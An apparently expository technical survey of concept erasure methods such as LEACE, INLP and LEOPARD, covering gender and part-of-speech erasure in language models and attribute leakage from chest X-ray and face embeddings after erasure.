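The 2023 experiment that erased part-of-speech information at every layer of LLaMA 7B covered three language models from Meta's LLaMA family and four from Pythia, a family of open models from the research group EleutherAI.

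The procedure fits an eraser at the first layer, edits the embeddings there, passes them to the next layer and repeats the process. Each eraser must be fitted after the earlier layers have been edited, because an edit at one layer changes the means and covariances at all later layers. Belrose and colleagues used about 4.2 million tokens (words or pieces of words) to fit the erasers and about the same number to test them. The part-of-speech tags came from a program called spaCy.

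The table gives the loss in bits per byte, where lower is better. The random edit deletes as many directions as the erasers do. The last column gives the loss of a predictor that uses each token's frequency and ignores the context.

| Model | No edit | Random | LEACE | SAL | Token frequencies only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 13B | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.84 | 3.26 | 2.90 |
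| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.79 | 3.53 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 3.44 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.64 | 0.66 | 3.57 | 4.17 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

SAL and LEACE delete the same directions, so most of the difference between them presumably comes from the range of the projection. But the version of SAL in this comparison also had no constant term, so it deleted part of the average embedding, which later layers may rely on. The experiment does not show how much each factor contributed.

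After LEACE, three of the four Pythia models also predicted text worse than token frequencies alone. In Pythia 6.9B, LEACE added 2.93 bits and SAL added 0.60 more than that, so most of the damage occurred with either method.

A language model needs part of speech to predict the next word, so some of this loss is the effect the experiment was meant to measure. The rest comes from removing other information along with part of speech, or from later layers receiving inputs unlike any in training. There is no separate W to score, because the model's task draws on everything in the embedding. Deleting 17 random directions at each layer barely affected most of the models, so the number of directions deleted does not by itself explain the loss.

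That control matters more for INLP, because its 360 deletions in the BERT experiment removed nearly half of the embedding's dimensions. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) argues that INLP makes random changes to embeddings while removing the target, and proposes replacing it in experiments of this kind.

### Stereotyped and factual gender in Llama

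Debiasing should make a language model less likely to predict that a lifeguard is a man, which is a stereotype, without affecting its prediction that a waitress is a woman, which is true by definition. *Debiasing Algorithm through Model Adaptation* (2023) gives each profession word a factual score for the gender in its meaning and a stereotypical score for the gender people associate with it. "Lifeguard" has a factual score of 0 and a stereotypical score of 0.6 towards male. The paper then uses a regression to estimate how strongly each score influences the gender that a model predicts.

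Holstege and colleagues used these prompts to compare three erasers on Llama models, with the stereotypical score as Z and the factual score as W. They edited the final-layer embeddings and kept the model's last layer, which reads them, frozen. The first two columns give the exponentials of the regression coefficients for Llama 2 7B, a 2023 model. A value of 1 means the score has no influence. The last column takes the logarithm to recover the factual coefficient and gives it as a share of its original value.

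| Edit | Stereotypical | Factual | Factual coefficient kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.59 | 15.71 | 100% |
| SAL | 0.80 | 5.90 | 64% |
| LEACE | 0.85 | 12.14 | 91% |
| SPLINCE | 0.79 | 24.27 | 116% |

All three erasers removed the model's reliance on stereotypes, but they had very different effects on its reliance on factual gender. SAL cut the factual coefficient by about a third and LEACE by about a tenth. On the exponential scale, these losses are 62% and 23%, so a reader comparing erasers needs to know which scale a paper uses.

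SPLINCE preserves the embedding's covariance with the factual score, yet the model's use of factual gender increased. Preserving this covariance does not keep a frozen model's output the same, because the edit also changes how the rest of the embedding contributes to the prediction. Whether an increase is welcome depends on the purpose. It does no harm if the model only becomes surer that a waitress is a woman, but it is still an unintended change.

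The stereotypical values all ended slightly below 1, so the stereotype now had a weak influence in the opposite direction. The covariance condition would produce this if words with a male meaning also tend to have a male stereotype. Suppose a model's preference for "he" is b_s times the stereotypical score x_s plus b_f times the factual score x_f. For the preference to have no covariance with x_s,

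b_s = −b_f Cov(x_s, x_f) / Var(x_s).

If the two scores are positively correlated and the model still uses factual gender, b_s must be negative. The same compensation made women look less like nurses in the two-coordinate example.

Other debiasing methods have a similar tradeoff. *Dual Debiasing* (2025) presents 2DAMA, a method that changes the model's weights to weaken stereotypes while protecting factual gender information, and reports the same two coefficients. 2DAMA preserved much of the factual signal but left slightly more gender bias than the version without that protection.

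### Measurements on newer models

In *GKnow*, Veloso and Schütze (2026) switched off the neurons that contributed most to stereotyped predictions in Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-7B. This also sharply reduced the models' ability to predict gender correctly from words such as "sister". Switching off neurons is not linear erasure, so these losses are a poor guide to how much LEACE would remove from the same models. But the experiment shows that stereotyped and factual gender remain entangled in models newer than Llama 2.

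Veloso and Schütze traced the entanglement to shared circuits, which are subsets of a model's components and connections that can reproduce a particular behaviour. In Llama, they isolated a circuit for predicting gender from stereotyped words, as in "The nurse identifies as". The same circuit fully recovered the model's performance on prompts that began with a pronoun, as in "She identifies as". A method that disables such a circuit is therefore very unlikely to preserve factual gender information.

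They also found that bias benchmarks can hide the loss. A model that gives "he" and "she" more equal probabilities after "the nurse" looks less biased. If it does the same after "the sister", it has lost knowledge of English, but a benchmark with only the first kind of sentence will still show an improvement. Their benchmark, GKnow, includes both kinds.

Gender also appears to be as easy to detect in newer embeddings as in BERT's. In *Linearity of Sensitive Concepts in Language Models*, Schröder, Vaquet and Hammer (2026) trained linear classifiers to detect gender in Bias in Bios from the embeddings of 11 model families, including Llama and DeepSeek models of up to 7 billion parameters. The classifiers scored 1.00 for ten families and 0.97 for DeBERTa, on a measure that combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. These embeddings therefore contain gender information that a linear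 eraser can target. Erasing it could still remove a different amount of occupation information than in BERT, since the loss depends on how clearly a model separates occupations as well as on how it encodes gender.

Razdan and Balamurugan (2026), in *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain*, applied erasers to newer models, two from the Qwen2.5 family and Llama-3.1-8B. They erased seven traits, such as sycophancy and humour, and trained new probes to detect them. Before the edit, the probes averaged 89.3% accuracy. Deleting one direction with LEACE reduced this to 66.3%, and deleting 20 with INLP reduced it to 66.9%, whereas deleting 20 random directions left it at 89.1%. Both erasers had only 120 examples to learn from, which helps explain why the traits remained detectable. Razdan and Balamurugan did not test how erasure affected correlated attributes, and they generated no text after it.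 Such a test would also have been hard to interpret, because an eraser that leaves much of a trait in place will usually remove less of any correlated attribute.

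## What can still be read after erasure

The traits in Razdan and Balamurugan's experiment stayed readable partly because the erasers had few examples to learn from. An erased attribute can also stay readable for reasons that more examples would not fix. Leakage takes four forms, and one embedding can have all of them:

- Nonlinear leakage occurs when a neural network or another nonlinear classifier can predict Z from the edited embedding.
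- Output leakage occurs when the classes that a multiclass linear classifier chooses reveal Z.
- Sampling leakage occurs when a linear probe can predict Z on new examples, because the eraser equalised the class means only in its own sample.
- Conditional leakage occurs when the embedding reveals Z among examples with the same value of W, for instance among nurses.

### Nonlinear leakage

In 2020, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues ran INLP on word embeddings until a linear probe predicted gender with 49.3% accuracy, about chance. A neural network with one hidden layer still reached 85.0% on the same vectors. The network could use differences between the classes other than their means.

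*Shielded Representations* (Iskander, Radinsky and Belinkov, 2023) repeated the test on the same data with a different nonlinear classifier, a support vector machine that classifies each word by its similarity to the training words. The table gives its accuracy at predicting gender after each eraser was applied.

| Eraser | Linear classifier | Nonlinear classifier |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
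| INLP | 55.0% | 94.4% |
| R-LACE | 53.8% | 92.5% |
| R-LACE on nonlinear features | 60.0% | 96.2% |
| IGBP | 56.6% | 69.9% |

The fourth row shows R-LACE applied to a fixed set of nonlinear functions of the embedding. This protected no better than ordinary R-LACE, so blocking one family of nonlinear classifiers may do little to block another. IGBP, Iskander and colleagues' own method, trains a small neural network to predict gender, moves each embedding towards the boundary where the network is undecided, and repeats with a new network. IGBP becomes INLP if the network is replaced with a linear probe.

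After INLP, gender could still be predicted with 85.0% accuracy in one test and 94.4% in the other. A single nonlinear probe therefore gives only a lower limit on how much information remains.

Linear erasure also leaves attributes readable in newer models. *MANCE* covers 13 language models with 0.5 to 27 billion parameters and three attributes: gender in biographies, the safety of a response, and sycophancy. After LEACE, a small neural network still predicted the attributes more accurately than always guessing the most common class, by 18 to 19 percentage points on average. Linear erasure removed most of the sycophancy signal, so the average for gender and safety alone must be higher.

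### Leakage through a classifier's outputs

A firm might keep its embeddings private and release only a classifier's decisions. Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell asked whether these decisions could still reveal gender after linear erasure, and the answer depends on the number of classes.

A theorem for the two-class case covers linear classifiers that assign a fixed probability δ to the label they favour and 1 − δ to the other. Leakage is the amount by which the best such classifier lowers the average logarithmic loss below that of a constant guess. The theorem guarantees that if the guarded embedding leaks less than ε, a binary decision based on that embedding also leaks less than ε.

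The proof relies on the fact that there are only a few ways to use a yes-or-no answer. Someone guessing gender from "nurse" or "surgeon" can guess one gender for nurses and the other for surgeons, or ignore the answer. Each of these strategies is itself a linear rule applied to the embedding, so no one can learn more about gender from the decision than they could by applying a linear rule directly.

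LEACE does not guarantee the premise of this theorem, because a linear rule can beat the majority guess even when the means are equal. In the two-coordinate example, the score that remains after erasure averages zero for both genders, but it is positive for 56% of women and 44% of men. Releasing the decision "nurse" or "surgeon" would reveal that difference.

A second result of Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell uses the accuracy of linear gender classifiers instead. If women and men are equally numerous and no linear classifier predicts gender with accuracy above 0.5 + ε, then the shares of women and men who receive a given decision from any two-class linear classifier differ by at most 2ε. For example, if the best linear gender classifier is 52% accurate, the shares differ by at most four percentage points, however unequal the gender balance is within each occupation.

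With four classes, the protection can fail completely. Suppose half the women are at (1, 1) and half at (−1, −1), while half the men are at (−1, 1) and half at (1, −1). Both groups have mean (0, 0), so the embedding linearly guards gender. A four-class classifier whose weight vectors are those same four points gives a woman at (1, 1) scores of 2, −2, 0 and 0, so it chooses the class that belongs to her cluster. It does the same for everyone else, so two of the classes contain only women and the other two only men.

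Each score is linear and has the same average for women and men. The leak arises when the classifier picks the largest score, which is not a linear operation. Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell generalise the example to any data that linear boundaries can divide into regions that each contain a single value of Z. For such data, there is a multiclass linear classifier whose outputs reveal Z almost perfectly. This undermines the argument, made in earlier work on INLP, that a language model's output layer cannot recover an erased attribute because the layer is linear. The layer computes linear scores, but the model then turns them into probabilities over many words.

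The theorem shows that there is a classifier that reveals the erased attribute, but a classifier trained to predict occupation may not resemble it. Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell applied R-LACE to BERT embeddings of biographies and trained ordinary classifiers to distinguish 15 random pairs of professions. The classifiers' decisions revealed very little about gender. When they instead trained two-label classifiers to reveal gender, the decisions revealed somewhat more, because R-LACE did not generalise perfectly to new biographies. Classifiers trained this way with four to eight labels recovered almost all the information about gender.

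Those labels no longer corresponded to occupations, so the multiclass result describes a worst case. This result matters most when someone else chooses the classifier. A set of labels followed by a gender predictor is in effect a small neural network with one hidden unit per label, which explains why it can recover information that a single linear probe cannot.

### Leakage on new data

The difference between the class means that remains on new data depends on how common the attribute is, as well as on d/n, the ratio of dimensions to fitting examples. If a share p of the fitting examples has Z = 1, He and colleagues put its squared length in whitened coordinates at about

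(d − 1) / (n p(1 − p)).

If each class follows a normal distribution, a linear probe aligned with the remaining difference would have an AUROC of

Φ(√((d − 1) / (2n p(1 − p)))).

The factor p(1 − p) makes rare attributes harder to erase. The formula gives 0.53 for 768-dimensional embeddings of 255,000 biographies, split almost equally between women and men. It gives 0.76 for 11,000 patients, 7.4% of whom have the attribute, and would give 0.65 if half of them had it.

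An attacker would usually do worse than this, because they also have to estimate the direction from a limited sample. He and colleagues therefore treat the formula as a rough upper limit. The owner can avoid the problem for linear probes by fitting the eraser on the embeddings to be released, if all of those embeddings are labelled.

### Imputation and conditional leakage

Imputation, or guessing Z from W alone, needs no embedding, so an eraser cannot prevent it when the recipient knows W.

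To measure how far it can go, take β = π₁ − π₀ as before, where π₁ and π₀ are the shares of people with Z = 1 and with Z = 0 who have W = 1. Choose one person from each group and rank them by W. The ranking is right with probability π₁(1 − π₀) and wrong with probability π₀(1 − π₁). In the remaining cases the two people have the same W, and AUROC counts a tie as half right. So

AUROC = 1/2 + [π₁(1 − π₀) − π₀(1 − π₁)]/2 = 1/2 + β/2.

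If β is negative, reversing the ranking gives an AUROC of 1/2 − β/2. The best AUROC from W alone is therefore 1/2 + |β|/2, which He and colleagues call the imputation ceiling. If 90% of women and 10% of men are nurses, β is 0.8 and the ceiling is 0.9.

Conditional leakage is the information about gender that the embedding adds to what occupation already reveals. If it adds none, the embedding depends on gender only through occupation. Someone who knew the occupation could then draw a random embedding from the distribution for that occupation, and it would be exactly as informative about gender as the real one. No attack on the embedding could therefore beat the ceiling set by occupation alone.

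An attack that beats the ceiling therefore proves conditional leakage, but staying below the ceiling does not rule it out. An attacker who sees only the edited embedding may be unable to tell nurses from surgeons, and so lose the benefit of imputation, but still be able to tell female nurses from male nurses. To detect this, He and colleagues give the attacker the true value of W and compute the AUROC separately for each value. They then average these AUROCs, weighting each by its number of pairs with different Z, and call the average the conditional AUROC. A value of 0.5 is chance level.

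Even full statistical independence from Z does not rule out conditional leakage. Let W and Z be independent fair coin flips, and let the edited embedding X′ be their exclusive-or, which is 1 when they differ and 0 when they match:

| W | Z | X′ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

Z is 1 in half the cases with X′ = 0 and in half the cases with X′ = 1, so no classifier, linear or nonlinear, can predict Z from X′ better than chance. But anyone who also knows W can work out Z exactly, so the conditional AUROC is 1 even though the imputation ceiling is only 0.5. A hospital that shared X′ together with W would therefore reveal Z, which it meant to hide. W and Z are not associated in this example. When they are, by Proposition 1, any embedding that is independent of Z but still informative about W must have some conditional leakage.

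For a binary Z, LEACE deletes one direction, but the difference between women and men may point one way among nurses and another way among surgeons. Suppose the two occupations are equally common and each is half female. Suppose also that women score one unit higher than men on some coordinate among nurses and one unit lower among surgeons. These differences cancel over the whole population, so LEACE does not remove them, and a linear probe trained on nurses can still use that coordinate to predict gender.

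### Chest X-rays

He and colleagues measured conditional leakage on CANDID-PTX, a collection of 19,237 chest X-rays from Dunedin Hospital in New Zealand, because a hospital might plausibly share embeddings of such images. The authorised task W is to detect pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, which appears in 3,196 images. The attribute Z is the presence of a chest tube, which reveals a patient's treatment history. Of the 1,423 images with a tube, 1,253 also show a pneumothorax. β is about 0.77, and the imputation ceiling is 0.886.

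Their attacker knows the tube status of some patients, as a participating hospital would for its own patients, and tries to infer it for the rest. They fitted the eraser on one group of patients, trained the attacker on a second, and tested both on a third. The attacker was either a logistic regression or a neural network with two hidden layers, whichever did better on validation data. The table gives AUROCs for embeddings from RAD-DINO, an image model trained on chest X-rays.

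| What the classifier predicts | Raw | After LEACE |
|---|---|---|
| Tube, from the embedding alone | 0.934 | 0.804 |
| Tube, among patients with the same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 |
| Tube, same diagnosis, logistic regression only | 0.822 | 0.606 |
| Pneumothorax, linear classifier | 0.907 | 0.731 |
| Pneumothorax, neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 |

After LEACE, the embeddings pass two common audits. A linear probe trained and tested on the data used to fit the eraser scores exactly 0.5, as LEACE guarantees. The attack from the embedding alone scores 0.804, below the ceiling, so an auditor who compared it with imputation would find no excess leakage. Yet an attacker who knows the diagnosis detects tubes with a conditional AUROC of 0.771, above the leakage threshold of 0.578. He and colleagues set that threshold by repeating the attack with shuffled tube labels, to allow for noise.

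The overall AUROC doesn't show this because it mostly compares patients with different diagnoses. Only about 20% of pairs made up of one patient with a tube and one without share a diagnosis. LEACE makes the comparisons between diagnoses harder, which lowers the overall AUROC, but it leaves much of the difference between patients with the same diagnosis. Measured as distance from 0.5, 73% of the conditional leakage remained.

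Several kinds of leakage contribute to the 0.771. When He and colleagues fitted LEACE on the embeddings to be released, which removes the sampling error, logistic regression reached 0.564 among patients without a pneumothorax and 0.530 among patients with one. This small linear conditional leakage can remain because LEACE's guarantee covers only the population as a whole. A neural network still reached 0.740 in the same test, so most of the information the attacker exploited was nonlinear.

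The correlated attribute showed the opposite pattern. AUROC for pneumothorax fell by 0.176 with the linear classifier but by only 0.021 with the neural network. LEACE left information about the diagnosis in the embedding, but linear classifiers could no longer use much of it. A hospital that trains a linear diagnostic model on the shared embeddings therefore loses more diagnostic performance than one that trains a neural network. An attacker who uses a neural network can still get around most of the protection.

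About 73% of the linear loss came from comparisons between a patient with a tube and one without. Before erasure, the linear classifier scored 0.949 at separating treated pneumothoraces from images with neither a pneumothorax nor a tube, and 0.886 for untreated ones. After erasure, these scores fell to 0.614 and 0.808, because the classifier had relied on the tube as evidence of pneumothorax and LEACE made the tube count against the diagnosis.

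Corollary 1, applied to the raw embeddings, predicted a loss of 0.146 on these mixed pairs, but the measured loss was 0.128. The prediction was too high because LEACE only partly equalised the means for new patients, as in the simulations with few fitting examples.

After LEACE, the score from the neural network trained only to diagnose pneumothorax ranked patients with tubes above those without at an AUC of 0.880, higher than the 0.804 of the attacker trained to find tubes. Imputation explains most of this, since tubes are a treatment for pneumothorax and an accurate diagnosis therefore helps predict who has one. The attacker was also trained on far fewer images, only about 200 of which showed tubes.

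Two other image models gave similar results. After LEACE, a neural network given the diagnosis detected tubes at 0.723 with DINOv2, a general-purpose model, and at 0.731 with BiomedCLIP, a model trained on biomedical images and text. The linear loss on pneumothorax was about 0.17 for both.

### An erasure that added information

Post-hoc orthogonalisation, a different defence proposed for chest X-ray embeddings, uses regression to predict each embedding from the protected attribute and subtracts the prediction. The hospital therefore needs the attribute label of every patient whose embedding it releases.

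He and colleagues found that the method increased conditional leakage in all three image models:

| Image model | Raw | After orthogonalisation |
|---|---|---|
| RAD-DINO | 0.877 | 0.944 |
| DINOv2 | 0.814 | 0.880 |
| BiomedCLIP | 0.803 | 0.946 |

The figures are conditional AUROCs for a neural network. Trying to remove information about an attribute can add it, as a simple case shows. The case uses only the occupation coordinate x₁ from the two-coordinate example, on which women average 0.8 and men −0.8. Orthogonalisation subtracts 0.8 from every woman and adds 0.8 to every man, so female nurses end up at about 0.2 and male nurses at about 1.8. The coordinate, which originally contained no information about gender within an occupation, now separates female from male nurses with an AUROC of 0.99.

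LEACE changes an embedding based on its coordinates, not the individual's label, so it cannot encode the label in the embedding in this way. If the embedding had only this one coordinate, LEACE would give everyone the same value.

### Faces and weaker associations

One pair of attributes gives only one value of β, so He and colleagues also used CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs with 40 binary labels such as "smiling" and "wearing earrings". They tested 85 pairs of attributes with |β| from 0 to 0.684, the highest being for smiling and high cheekbones. They took the embeddings from four image models: CLIP, SigLIP, DINOv2 and MAE.

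After LEACE, linear probes averaged between 0.538 and 0.554 on new faces, depending on the image model. This is close to the 0.55 that the sampling formula gives for about 93,000 fitting images and an attribute that half of them have. A neural network reached 0.863 to 0.903 on the same embeddings. Given the true value of W, the attacker had a conditional AUROC of 0.860 to 0.900, so LEACE left between 91.5% and 97.3% of the conditional leakage in place.

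The last two AUROC ranges are nearly equal, which suggests that most of this leakage is nonlinear and would exist with or without an association. The linear part was smaller and depended on the association. For CLIP, a logistic regression given W averaged 0.579 over all pairs and 0.619 over the most strongly associated third. The retention figures are therefore good evidence that linear erasure fails against neural networks, but weaker evidence about the conflict between global and within-W guardedness.

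Erasure damaged W much less in the faces than in the X-rays. Pairs of faces with different values of Z accounted for 76% to 80% of the linear loss. The loss on these pairs was 0.011 to 0.014 overall and 0.031 to 0.039 in the most associated third, where |β| still averaged only 0.226. With a neural network, the loss was at most 0.003. Corollary 1, applied to the raw embeddings, explained 92% to 96% of the variation in linear loss between pairs, so someone who owns embeddings could use it to decide whether the loss from erasure is acceptable.

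The X-ray results come from a single hospital and one pair of attributes. Each test group contained only 34 images with a tube but no pneumothorax, and the attacker's validation data contained between one and nine such images. He and colleagues therefore had to choose attackers by overall performance, which probably understates the leakage for DINOv2 and BiomedCLIP. They had also explored the same X-rays before fixing their hypotheses, whereas they set aside 80% of the people in CelebA until the main experiment. All attributes in both datasets were binary, and the CelebA attributes are stand-ins for sensitive ones.

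### Do nonlinear erasers close the gap?

Nonlinear erasers are meant to make the whole distribution of embeddings, not only its mean, the same for every value of Z. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (Saillenfest and Lemberger, 2025) introduces LEOPARD, which does this with an orthogonal projection. LEOPARD compares how similar embeddings are within each gender and across genders, and searches for a subspace in which the two kinds of similarity match. The user chooses how many dimensions to keep. A "cascaded" version applies an orthogonal form of LEACE first, because the search alone has difficulty removing strong linear signals.

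*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) replaces the projection with a pair of neural networks. An encoder compresses each embedding into a code of 512 numbers, and a decoder has to rebuild the original embedding from the code and the gender label. Training penalises errors in the rebuilt embedding and any statistical dependence between code and gender. Since the decoder receives gender separately, the encoder has no need to store it. If the code X′ is independent of Z, the information it keeps is

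I(X; X′) = H(X | Z) − H(X | X′, Z).

The last term is the uncertainty about the embedding that remains when the decoder has both the code and the label. If the decoder reconstructs the embedding perfectly, this term is zero and the code keeps as much information as perfect erasure allows.

The table compares these methods on BERT embeddings from Bias in Bios. All accuracies come from neural networks. Always guessing the more common gender gives about 54% accuracy. FaRM (2022) and KRaM (2023) are nonlinear erasers. Obliviator (2025) removes dependence measured on a large set of nonlinear features, and one version uses occupation labels to protect W.

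| Eraser | Gender | Occupation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4% | 80.0% |
| FaRM | 58.8% | 55.6% |
| KRaM | 56.4% | 51.4% |
| LEOPARD, cascaded, 50 dimensions kept | 54.1% | 54.1% |
| LEOPARD, cascaded, 150 dimensions kept | 55.9% | 65.5% |
| Obliviator | about 56% | about 56% |
| Obliviator with occupation labels | about 56% | about 61% |
| Encoder and decoder (2026) | about 56% | about 74% |

The first five rows come from Saillenfest and Lemberger and the last three from *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, which used deeper probes, so small differences between the two sets mean little, but large ones are informative. Erasers that all reduced gender prediction to about 56% left occupation accuracy between 51% and 74%. Much of the occupation information that the older methods destroyed could therefore have been kept while still hiding gender.

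The best result is still about six points below the accuracy before erasure. Some of that loss must be unavoidable, because the proof that the new method preserves all other information assumes that this information is independent of gender, and occupation is not. The published figure is also the best of five training runs, chosen for its trade-off between gender and occupation, though the competing methods had the same advantage. The method also worked on other models. On DeepSeek-LLM-7B, it kept occupation accuracy at about 76% with gender accuracy at 57%. On Llama-3.2-1B, it kept occupation accuracy at about 81%, but gender could still be predicted with 63% accuracy.

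*MANCE* edits embeddings in small steps. It trains a neural network to predict Z, finds the change that would most affect the network's prediction, and keeps only the part of that change that lies along directions in which nearby unedited embeddings vary. The strongest version starts by removing differences in the means and in part of the covariances. *MANCE* tests gender erasure on 13 language models, limiting how far occupation accuracy may fall. With a limit of one percentage point, the accuracy of gender prediction fell to within half a point of always guessing the majority gender on three models. With a limit of five points, it fell that far on 12 models. Obliviator did not reach this level on any of the 13 models at either limit.

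These results look better than those in the table, but the test was easier for the eraser. The probes had only one hidden layer and 7,200 training examples, while the encoder and decoder had five hidden layers and used the full dataset, which is much larger. For each limit, the reported step was also chosen for having the least leakage on the test data, which favours methods that produce many steps to choose from.

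The choice of measure can also change the ranking of erasers. Saillenfest and Lemberger also computed the description length of gender, which reflects how difficult gender is for a probe to predict. By that measure FaRM erased gender most thoroughly, although the accuracy of predicting gender after FaRM was among the highest for the nonlinear erasers.

An attacker who knows how an eraser works may be able to reverse it. Saillenfest and Lemberger criticise FaRM and KRaM for learning functions that are invertible in principle. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* reports that, in an experiment on steering toxicity in Qwen2.5-7B, one invertible edit reduced a new probe's accuracy at detecting toxic prompts from 86.8% to 71.3%. Undoing the edit brought it back to 84.9%. An attacker cannot undo a projection such as LEACE or LEOPARD in this way.

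The gender accuracies in the table do not measure conditional leakage, because none of the attackers knew the occupation. By Proposition 1, such leakage is unavoidable when W has two values, but with 28 occupations it could in principle be avoided. An embedding could distinguish between occupations with the same share of women as the whole population without revealing anything about gender within them. It could not do so for nurses and surgeons, unless differences involving other occupations happened to cancel theirs.

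The TPR gap gives some indication of what gender information remains within occupations. When LEOPARD kept 50 dimensions, gender prediction fell to 54.1% and the gap for a neural occupation classifier fell from 0.156 to 0.082. Small occupations would produce some gap by chance, but the classifier may also still be using gender information that an attack on the whole population does not detect.

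## A guarantee about labels is not a guarantee about the concept

The attacks described so far all try to predict a label, such as the pronouns in a biography. People who erase an attribute usually want a conclusion about the concept behind the label, for example that a hiring classifier ignores gender or that a language model relies on grammar. The reasoning from label to concept has five steps:

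1. After the edit, no linear classifier can predict the label.
2. The label tracks the concept.
3. So the model can no longer use the concept.
4. The edit removed nothing else.
5. So any change in the model's behaviour measures how much it relied on the concept.

LEACE guarantees the first statement, exactly on the data used to fit it and approximately on new data. The other statements need separate evidence. Elazar and colleagues, whose amnesic probing depends on all of these statements, warned that the information they removed only approximates the abstract property, and they urged caution about causal interpretations.

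### What the labels record

For their test on word embeddings, Ravfogel and colleagues took the gender labels from the vectors' positions along h, the line from "she" to "he". A word such as "nurse" counts as female if its vector lies far enough towards "she", whatever the word means. A threshold on h therefore separates the two groups by construction, so a linear classifier's perfect accuracy before the edit reveals little about how the vectors encode gender. Haghighatkhah and colleagues built their labels the same way, so the same reservation applies to their comparison of INLP with mean projection.

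The labels depend only on h, but an eraser generally has to delete a different direction. If the vectors are normally distributed with covariance matrix Σ, the means of the two groups differ along Σh, so mean projection deletes Σh. This is the same direction as h only if h is a principal axis of the data. Otherwise, Σh also includes other attributes that tend to accompany a lean towards "he" or "she" in this vocabulary.

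Ravfogel and colleagues concluded that dozens to hundreds of directions span gender in these embeddings. But a few directions may encode gender while the rest encode features that correlate with it, such as topic. The labels don't show which explanation is correct, because nobody labelled the words by their meaning.

A label can also combine distinctions that matter very differently to a model, and a single figure for the whole label hides those differences. Elazar and colleagues found that BERT predicted hidden words with 57.0% accuracy, which fell to 33.3% when they erased all the distinctions among 12 parts of speech. Erasing only the distinction between determiners (words such as "the") and other words reduced accuracy to 51.0%, while erasing only the distinction between nouns and other words reduced it to 55.8%. Random deletions left it between 56.0% and 56.5%.

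### Why a guarded model can still use the concept

*LEACE* gives an argument for the third step. A model can use Z only if its outputs contain information about Z, and the outputs can't contain more of that information than the hidden states do. So if no classifier in some family can predict Z from the hidden states, the model can't use Z, provided the family is expressive enough relative to the model. Linear classifiers don't meet that condition when nonlinear layers follow the edit.

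Elazar and colleagues found that later layers can recover much of what an eraser deletes. They used INLP to erase part of speech from one layer of BERT, then trained new probes on the layers after it, with every word visible. When they edited one of the first seven layers, the later probes were only 5.7 to 12.7 percentage points less accurate than probes on the unedited model. When they edited a higher layer, the loss was 16.6 to 46.4 points. They did not edit BERT's special marker tokens, so the later layers may have used information from those tokens, or nonlinear information that INLP left behind. Erasing part of speech again at every layer, as *LEACE* does, counters this recovery but doesn't stop a layer from using nonlinear information in its own input.

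The premise about outputs is also false in general, because an output can depend on Z without containing any information about it. For example, if W and Z are independent fair coin flips, their exclusive-or contains no information about Z, but changing Z alone always changes the result.

A linear score can also meet the guarantee while depending heavily on gender. In the two-coordinate example with nurses and surgeons, guarding gender leaves only the score s = x₁ − 0.8x₂. Women and men have the same average score, so s meets the guarantee. But the average female nurse scores 0.2, and changing her gender coordinate from 1 to −1 while keeping her occupation coordinate fixed raises her score to 1.8.

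He and colleagues' proposition implies that some dependence of this kind is unavoidable when gender and occupation are associated and the average score still differs between nurses and surgeons. Ravfogel and colleagues call a classifier trained on guarded embeddings "oblivious" to the attribute, which could mislead readers into thinking that a person's gender makes no difference to the decision.

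### Features that change with the concept

Kumar and colleagues propose that an eraser should remove the concept-causal features of an embedding and leave the others intact. A feature is concept-causal if its value changes when someone changes the concept and makes the corresponding change to the input. In practice, they would accept an eraser that leaves some concept-causal features behind, but not one that removes correlated task features. Linear guardedness, by contrast, requires zero covariance with the label, even if this harms task performance.

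In the additive model X = Wu + Zv + noise, changing Z from −1 to 1 while holding W fixed moves the embedding by 2v, so an eraser that targets concept-causal features would delete v. To achieve guardedness, an eraser must instead delete v + ru, where r is the correlation between W and Z. The two targets are the same only when the attributes are uncorrelated. In the nurse example, deleting v leaves the occupation coordinate unchanged, and that coordinate still predicts gender correctly for 88% of people.

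For a real biography, such as a surgeon's, "changing the concept" of gender can mean at least two things. An editor could replace "he" with "she" and leave the rest alone. The surgeon's specialism and choice of words would stay the same, so features that record them would not be concept-causal. Or one could ask how the biography would have read if the surgeon had lived as a woman. Her training, specialism and even occupation might have been different, and far more of the embedding would count as gender. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that for most sensitive concepts, nobody knows the right change to make to the input.

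### Counterfactual pairs

In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) use the first kind of change to define a concept's direction. They define a concept as any factor that someone can vary in isolation, and specify it by counterfactual pairs of words, which differ only in that factor. For gender, these include man–woman and king–queen.

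Two concepts are causally separable if every combination of their values is possible. Gender and the choice between English and French are separable, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" fill all four combinations. Gender and occupation are also separable, because "waiter", "waitress", "actor" and "actress" do the same. The definition doesn't depend on how often each word occurs, so two concepts can be causally separable and still strongly correlated in a body of text.

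The pairs lead to a direction through the last step of a language model's computation. The model has an output vector γ(y) for each word y, and the word's probability is proportional to exp(x·γ(y)), where x is the embedding of the text so far. The log odds of "queen" against "king" are therefore

x·(γ(queen) − γ(king)).

If the differences for all the gender pairs point in the same direction, that direction measures gender for every pair. Park and colleagues contrast this kind of direction with what a probe learns. If French texts were disproportionately about men, a probe for French could use gender as evidence, but a direction taken from pairs that differ only in language would not include gender.

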